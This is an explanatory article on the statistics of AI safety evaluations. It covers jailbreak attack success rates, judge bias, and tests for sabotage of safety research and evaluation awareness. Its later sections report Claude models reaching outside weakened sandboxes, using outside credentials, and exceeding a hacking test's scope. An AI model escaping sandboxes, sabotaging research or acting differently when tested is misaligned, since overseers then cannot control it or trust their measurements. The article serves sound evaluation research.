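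Chouldechova and colleagues say the comparison is like judging a new treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. Both figures can be accurate without showing which treatment is better. A fairer test would have given Greedy Coordinate Gradient 392 attempts at each request too, by using 392 of the 500 versions of the request that it produces during its search.

### The same average with more successes

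Huang and others also claimed that some sampling settings make models more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-sample success rate stayed near 0.2 in almost all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. The chance of at least one success in 49 samples rose steadily with temperature.

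The two rates diverged because temperature changed how success was spread across requests. At higher temperatures, the model complied less often with many of the requests, but fewer requests had a success probability of practically zero. An invented example with ten requests shows the effect:

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability, two requests | 1.00 | 0.80 |
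| Success probability, eight requests | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average one-sample rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| At least one success in 49 samples | 0.20 | 0.94 |

The one-sample rate rose noticeably with temperature for the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, so the original claim is partly right for that model.

Extra attempts can also make a jailbreak look better than no jailbreak. Chu and others compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models and counted a request as a success if any of about 50 attempts worked, but they gave their baseline, the harmful request in its original wording, only one attempt. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the success rate was 0.31 for the baseline and 0.88 for the best method. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the original wording 50 attempts at a temperature of 2, its rate was 0.83, while most of the published methods had scored below 0.6.

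The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so the small gap between them means little. The 0.83 may also be too high, because wrongful passes accumulate over 50 attempts and Chouldechova and colleagues assume a perfect judge at this stage of their argument. The experiment still shows that a method given 50 attempts should be compared with a baseline given the same number.

### When the judge changes the order

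Two studies can count attempts in the same way and still disagree because of the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues point to results that Andriushchenko and others published for one attack on two Claude models:

| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

Sonnet is the more vulnerable model when fixed rules score the outputs, but Haiku is more vulnerable when ChatGPT scores them. The two judges' success rates differ by 4 points for Sonnet and 40 for Haiku, and the rates alone can't show which judge is more accurate.

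Some causes of such uneven errors are known. Andriushchenko and others noticed that both of their judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's particular style of safe answer as compliance, a problem that seldom arose with other models. Errors can also depend on the attack. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense to the request, which may provoke confused answers that a judge misclassifies as harmful. The judge in the 2023 study flagged responses that contained only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text, until the researchers filtered them out.

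### Two conditions for comparing rates

From these cases Chouldechova and colleagues derive two conditions that together justify comparing two success rates.

*Conceptual coherence* requires that the two rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare. This usually means using the same success criterion, number of attempts and rule for combining attempts. Rates with the same name can still measure different quantities. In one study, "Top-1" means the share of requests for which at least one of several jailbreak prompts works. In another, it means the success rate of the single best prompt over all requests. If two prompts each work on a different half of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second 50%.

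*Measurement validity* requires each rate to measure its quantity accurately, so the judge must measure both systems equally well. The earlier example of two models showed that equal judge accuracy does not ensure this, and using one judge for everything does not ensure it either.

Validity also depends on which requests are tested. Chu and others reported success rates above 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests against the policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule. Many only asked whether the model *could* do something. Helpful answers to such questions raise the attack success rate, and neither drawing more samples nor using a judge that detects compliance better corrects this.

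Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that studies define the quantity they are estimating and report the judge's performance separately for each model and each attack. They found that many papers define their success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from the published code. Other researchers usually can't fix this later unless the original team kept a record of every response.

### What two automated evaluations disclose

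Bloom, the Anthropic tool described earlier, uses language models to run conversations and grade them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did the same in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four models the role of research assistant at an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research.

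| | Gupta and colleagues | Souly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generations | 100 runs in a suite, three suites per model and behaviour | Number of runs per scenario not stated |
| Judge | Claude Opus 4.1 | An LLM grader, not named |
| Validation | 40 transcripts with human scores | Human review of some flagged runs |
| Uncertainty | Standard deviation across the three suites | No intervals in the text |

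Gupta and colleagues chose their judge by comparing 11 candidates' scores with the human scores. Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, about three per behaviour, so they provide little evidence of the judge's accuracy on any one behaviour.

A rank correlation can also be high when all the scores are too high or too low, so it doesn't show how many transcripts fall on the wrong side of the pass threshold of 7 out of 10. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by grouping scores into low, medium and high, and they found the best agreement in the low and high groups. They also report having refined the judge's instructions using the failures of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which probably helped those two models do best.

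The error bars show how much the rate varied between suites. A 95% interval for the average rate would be much wider than these bars, extending about 2.5 standard deviations to either side if the suites' rates vary roughly normally. Because Bloom writes new scenarios for each suite, that interval would include the variation between scenarios, but not the judge's bias.

In a separate test of Bloom, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten unusual traits and compared each with the same model without the instruction, using 50 runs per suite. The scores clearly separated the two versions for every trait except self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect large differences, but weaker evidence for the absolute rates, which also depend on the model that runs the conversation. For one trait, the average gap between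 the two versions was about 6 points with most of the models used to run the conversation, but only 1 point with GPT-5.

### Several branches in one run

In the institute's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again, which it often does when the tested model refuses or mentions being tested. One run can therefore have several branches.

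Souly and colleagues report three rates for runs with several branches. Suppose a model mentions being tested in the first two branches of a run but not in the third. The run scores 0 if only the last branch counts, 1 if any branch is enough, and 2/3 if the branches are averaged. The last branch tends to show the least suspicion because suspicion in one branch often prompts another try.

Under the any-branch rate, some models have more chances of a false flag than others. Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 refused much more often than Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, so their runs probably had more branches.

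The grader's sabotage figures are any-branch rates, and they were low but not zero for the tested models. People reviewed a subset of the flagged runs and found that every flag was false, mostly because the model had reasonably justified doing less than the best possible work. If the other flags were also false, the differences between the models' rates reflect only the grader's mistakes.

Souly and colleagues rely on the human review and report finding no sabotage. Reviewing flagged runs cannot show how much sabotage the grader missed. Without the number of runs, readers also can't calculate an upper limit on the true rate.

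In the same study, the judge measured two systems unequally. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it, while the rate for GPT-5 was zero. But the institute could not see GPT-5's reasoning, and GPT-5 writes less text when it uses tools. The judge therefore had less text to check for such remarks, so the zero doesn't show that GPT-5 was less suspicious. Souly and colleagues point out this limitation.

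### Counts and margins in developers' reports

Developers publish most of their test results in *system cards*, which describe a model and its pre-release evaluations. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's election-integrity results as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 but "within the margin of error". It also describes the share of harmless responses to single requests as slightly lower but doesn't mention a margin of error, so readers of the summary can't tell whether that difference is larger than chance would produce.

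When an evaluation reports raw counts, readers can calculate the margin of error themselves. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of a hacking test in nine of the UK institute's 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. The model had internet access and lacked its usual cyber safeguards, so the rate does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

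Reporting the number of both sessions and scenarios is even more useful. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 2,300 sessions over about 1,150 scenarios for the card's automated behaviour audit. Two sessions per scenario are too few to estimate the rate on any one scenario, but enough to separate differences between scenarios from generation noise.

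For the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator examined each audit transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the model internally treated the situation as a test and acted on that. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that confusing wording and incomplete results leave the true prevalence unclear.

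If each of these audits had 2,300 sessions, the gap between 43% and 36% would be 4.9 standard errors if all sessions were independent, and 3.4 if the two sessions on each scenario always agreed. The gap between 36% and 35% would be less than one standard error. Chance would then be unlikely to explain the larger gap, but the gap might still arise because the tools or the judge detect this state more easily in one model than in another.

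### A difference of 0.2 percentage points

A *sandbox* is an environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. In November 2026 Help Net Security reported results from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%.

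It is unclear from these percentages whether a program or a judge model counted the violations, so they may not be judged rates. A program could find many of the violations in a log of the files the agent opened. Deciding whether the agent did something wrong with what it found takes more judgement.

The measured rate can depend heavily on which event is counted. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that is probably the source of these figures. The test gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and places something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. Comparing one model's rate of reaching outside with another's rate of misaligned behavior would repeat the mistake in the 0.89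 and 0.31 comparison.

Even with perfect grading, 3.1% and 3.3% are very hard to tell apart. Suppose these are the true rates and an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent trials needed for each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.031 and p₂ = 0.033, this is 7.85 × 0.062 / 0.000004, or roughly 120,000. With 1,000 trials each, Mythos 5.2 would have 31 violations and Opus 5.5 would have 33. The 95% interval for the difference would run from 1.3 points in favour of Opus 5.5 to 1.7 points in favour of Mythos 5.2.

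Distinguishing 3.1% from 39% takes only about 20 trials per model. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a lower tendency to escape, which is a safe description of the change since Mythos 5 but would not be justified as a comparison with Opus 5.5.

Running both models on the same scenarios could reduce the number of trials, but the evaluator would still need about 4,000 different scenarios even in the most favourable case. In that case, each model always behaves the same way on a given scenario, and the two differ only on the 1 in 500 scenarios where Opus 5.5 breaks out and Mythos 5.2 does not.

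If a judge graded the runs, it could have produced the whole gap by wrongly flagging an extra 0.2% of one model's harmless runs. Checking for an error that small would take thousands of labels. For most purposes, an evaluator could instead decide in advance how large a difference would matter. With 1,000 independent trials per model and accurate grading, results like these would rule out a difference of more than 2 percentage points in either direction.
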